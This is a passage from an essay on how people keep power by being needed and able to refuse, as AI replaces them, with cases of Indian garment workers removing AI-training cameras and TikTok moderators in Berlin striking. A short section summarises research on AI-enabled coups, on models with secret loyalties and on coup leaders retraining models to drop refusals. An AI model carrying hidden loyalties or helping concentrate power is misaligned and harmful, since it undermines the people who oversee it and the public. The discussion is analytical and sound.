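Replaceable people have more power if they refuse together, but a system can still succeed if it has enough other people to ask. The courier company's agent can cope with half the passers-by refusing. If 90% joined the refusal, acceptance would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the agent would need about 920 requests for a 99% chance of getting its photograph, which software can easily send if there are enough phones nearby. But if three of the city's four customs brokers refused, the chance of finding one free would drop from 94% to 50%.

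To refuse effectively, people need a shared grievance and a way to contact one another, as well as being hard to replace. Data workers often lack that contact because many work alone and have signed clauses that forbid them to discuss their jobs. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a new international network whose first online meeting drew more than a hundred people in late November. When one participant asked how to organise where no community existed yet, an experienced worker from Venezuela advised starting by talking to others and collecting information. The network plans to support labour disputes and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

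### Garment workers who took off the cameras

In the spring of 2026, workers at two garment factories near Delhi resisted wearing cameras on their heads. A start-up called Egolab.AI was recording their hands at work, and AI companies use such footage to train robots. The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*, republished from openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 of the workers. The workers received a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. Nobody had told them why they had to wear them, and some of their managers didn't know either. A few tailors opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips with sound.

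Egolab promised in its sales material that workers volunteered and could stop at any time, but supervisors told people who took the cameras off to put them back on. Workers responded by repeatedly removing them, which made the footage useless. According to one manager, no worker kept a camera on for all eight hours.

Strikes over pay were spreading through the area at the same time. At one of the factories, owned by the multinational Pearl Global, more than 1,000 people gathered at the gate and refused to go in. They returned after the company agreed to follow the state minimum wage, which the government had raised by 35% during the unrest. One tailor's monthly pay rose by about 22%, from 15,108 to 18,500 rupees. The recording ended at both factories after two weeks.

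The higher pay was a real success, though strikers across the region deserve much of the credit because they had pushed the government to act. It is less certain that resistance ended the recording, because neither factory gave a reason and the start-up may have planned only a short trial. But resistance probably helped, since people who keep taking off their cameras produce poor training data.

These workers had no strong union. New Left Review describes unionising in the Delhi industrial belt as nearly impossible because of contract labour and fragmented supply chains. But the workers shared a factory floor, where they could compare what they had found on the memory cards, and the factory still needed them to make clothes.

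They didn't stop the wider industry from collecting such footage. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described a woman packing aprons at a textile factory in southern India who was wearing a camera for the third time. She learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots. If one factory's workers refuse, the start-up can ask another factory, much as an agent can ask another passer-by if the first refuses.

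### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

TikTok's moderators in Berlin had a union and a shared grievance, but they had already lost much of their bargaining power because the company planned in 2025 to close their department and give the work to AI and outside contractors. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, recorded 150 planned cuts among the moderators and 15 in TikTok's livestreaming division. *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the moderators held a one-day strike in July. They held a four-day strike in September. Their slogan, quoted by the European Federation of Journalists, was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

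The union, ver.di, wanted severance worth three years' salary and twelve months' notice, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025). TikTok refused to negotiate a collective agreement. The layoffs went ahead, and an arbitration committee set minimum severance at €17,000, with more for long service, children or a disability, as Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set* reports. For comparison, three years of full-time work at Germany's 2025 minimum wage paid about €80,000.

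A strike pressures an employer by withdrawing work the employer wants. TikTok had already decided to do without these moderators, so a strike could threaten little more than temporary disruption. The severance was still worth having, but a German works council can usually obtain a severance plan without a strike, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes added.

Outsourcing can weaken workers' position even before AI replaces them. After its contract with Meta ended, a contractor laid off 2,062 content moderators in Barcelona. More than half had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a minority union asked a court in September to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation. The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package. Even if the contractor did nothing wrong,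 workers are in a weak position when their employer depends on a client that can move all the work elsewhere.

### Being needed as a check on power

Governments and whole economies also depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is a major reason why they serve human interests as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Companies must pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content.

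If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence could weaken. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour. If that share falls, households have less money to spend unless they get income another way, and companies have less reason to make what households want. A government that taxes AI companies' profits has less need to develop its citizens' skills. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. Companies that profit from the change could also use their wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse.

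This outcome can occur without anyone intending it, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply may lose out to competitors, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals.

Soldiers and police are the clearest case, because they can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. A leader with AI systems that obeyed only him could replace many of those people. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI models with secret loyalties, and of a small group keeping the most powerful models to itself. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to check for secret loyalties.

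Such a model might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened soldier would. But a coup leader who controlled the model's training could remove the refusal more easily than he could change the minds of 10,000 soldiers.

### Needed people without power, and protected people without work

Being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them. After the Black Death made labour scarce in Europe, peasants in much of the west gained higher wages and more freedom, while landlords in much of the east eventually tied peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour can be a motive for serfdom, because free workers become expensive. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can leave or refuse, so the conditions for taking part voluntarily matter here too.

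Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this. They claim only that a government's dependence on people limits how badly it can treat them and survive, not that it makes the government kind. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, and the guards have families. But the long history of slavery shows that this limit is weak.

The opposite objection is that societies protect many people whose work they don't need. Retired people receive pensions and children go to school. Norway earns a lot from oil but has remained a democracy, and its government saves much of the money in a public fund. If people owned shares in AI companies, or received part of the profits through taxes, they could live well without having to work for pay.

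These examples show that law, votes and ownership can protect people who don't work. But pensioners and children live in countries that still need most other adults to work, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. No country has yet relied on these protections when it needed almost nobody's work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights before. Ownership is also unequal, with the richest tenth of American households holding roughly nine tenths of the shares.

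Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, when people would probably notice and fight back. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down.

Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but some of the main ways to resist, such as strikes and soldiers' refusals, depend on the people resisting being needed. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early, when people can still bargain for voting rights, contracts or shares that will outlast their jobs. TikTok's moderators would have had more leverage while the company still relied on them, but they had less reason to strike then.

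### Keeping the leverage without the degrading work

Wiener objected to using people as cogs and levers, and his objection applies to many of the jobs people do as components of AI systems. But replacing these workers with machines also takes away their power to stop the system by refusing to work. A moderator who hates watching violent videos all day may be glad when AI takes over the job, but still be worse off without the wage or the power to strike.

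Keeping dull jobs just to preserve this leverage would be a poor solution because it would waste people's lives, and someone who approves forty route plans without reading them provides no restraint. The jobs most worth keeping are those where a refusal can stop serious harm and a replacement isn't immediately available, as in a missile warning centre or an army unit. The people in them also need the conditions for real control, including protection from punishment when they refuse. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.
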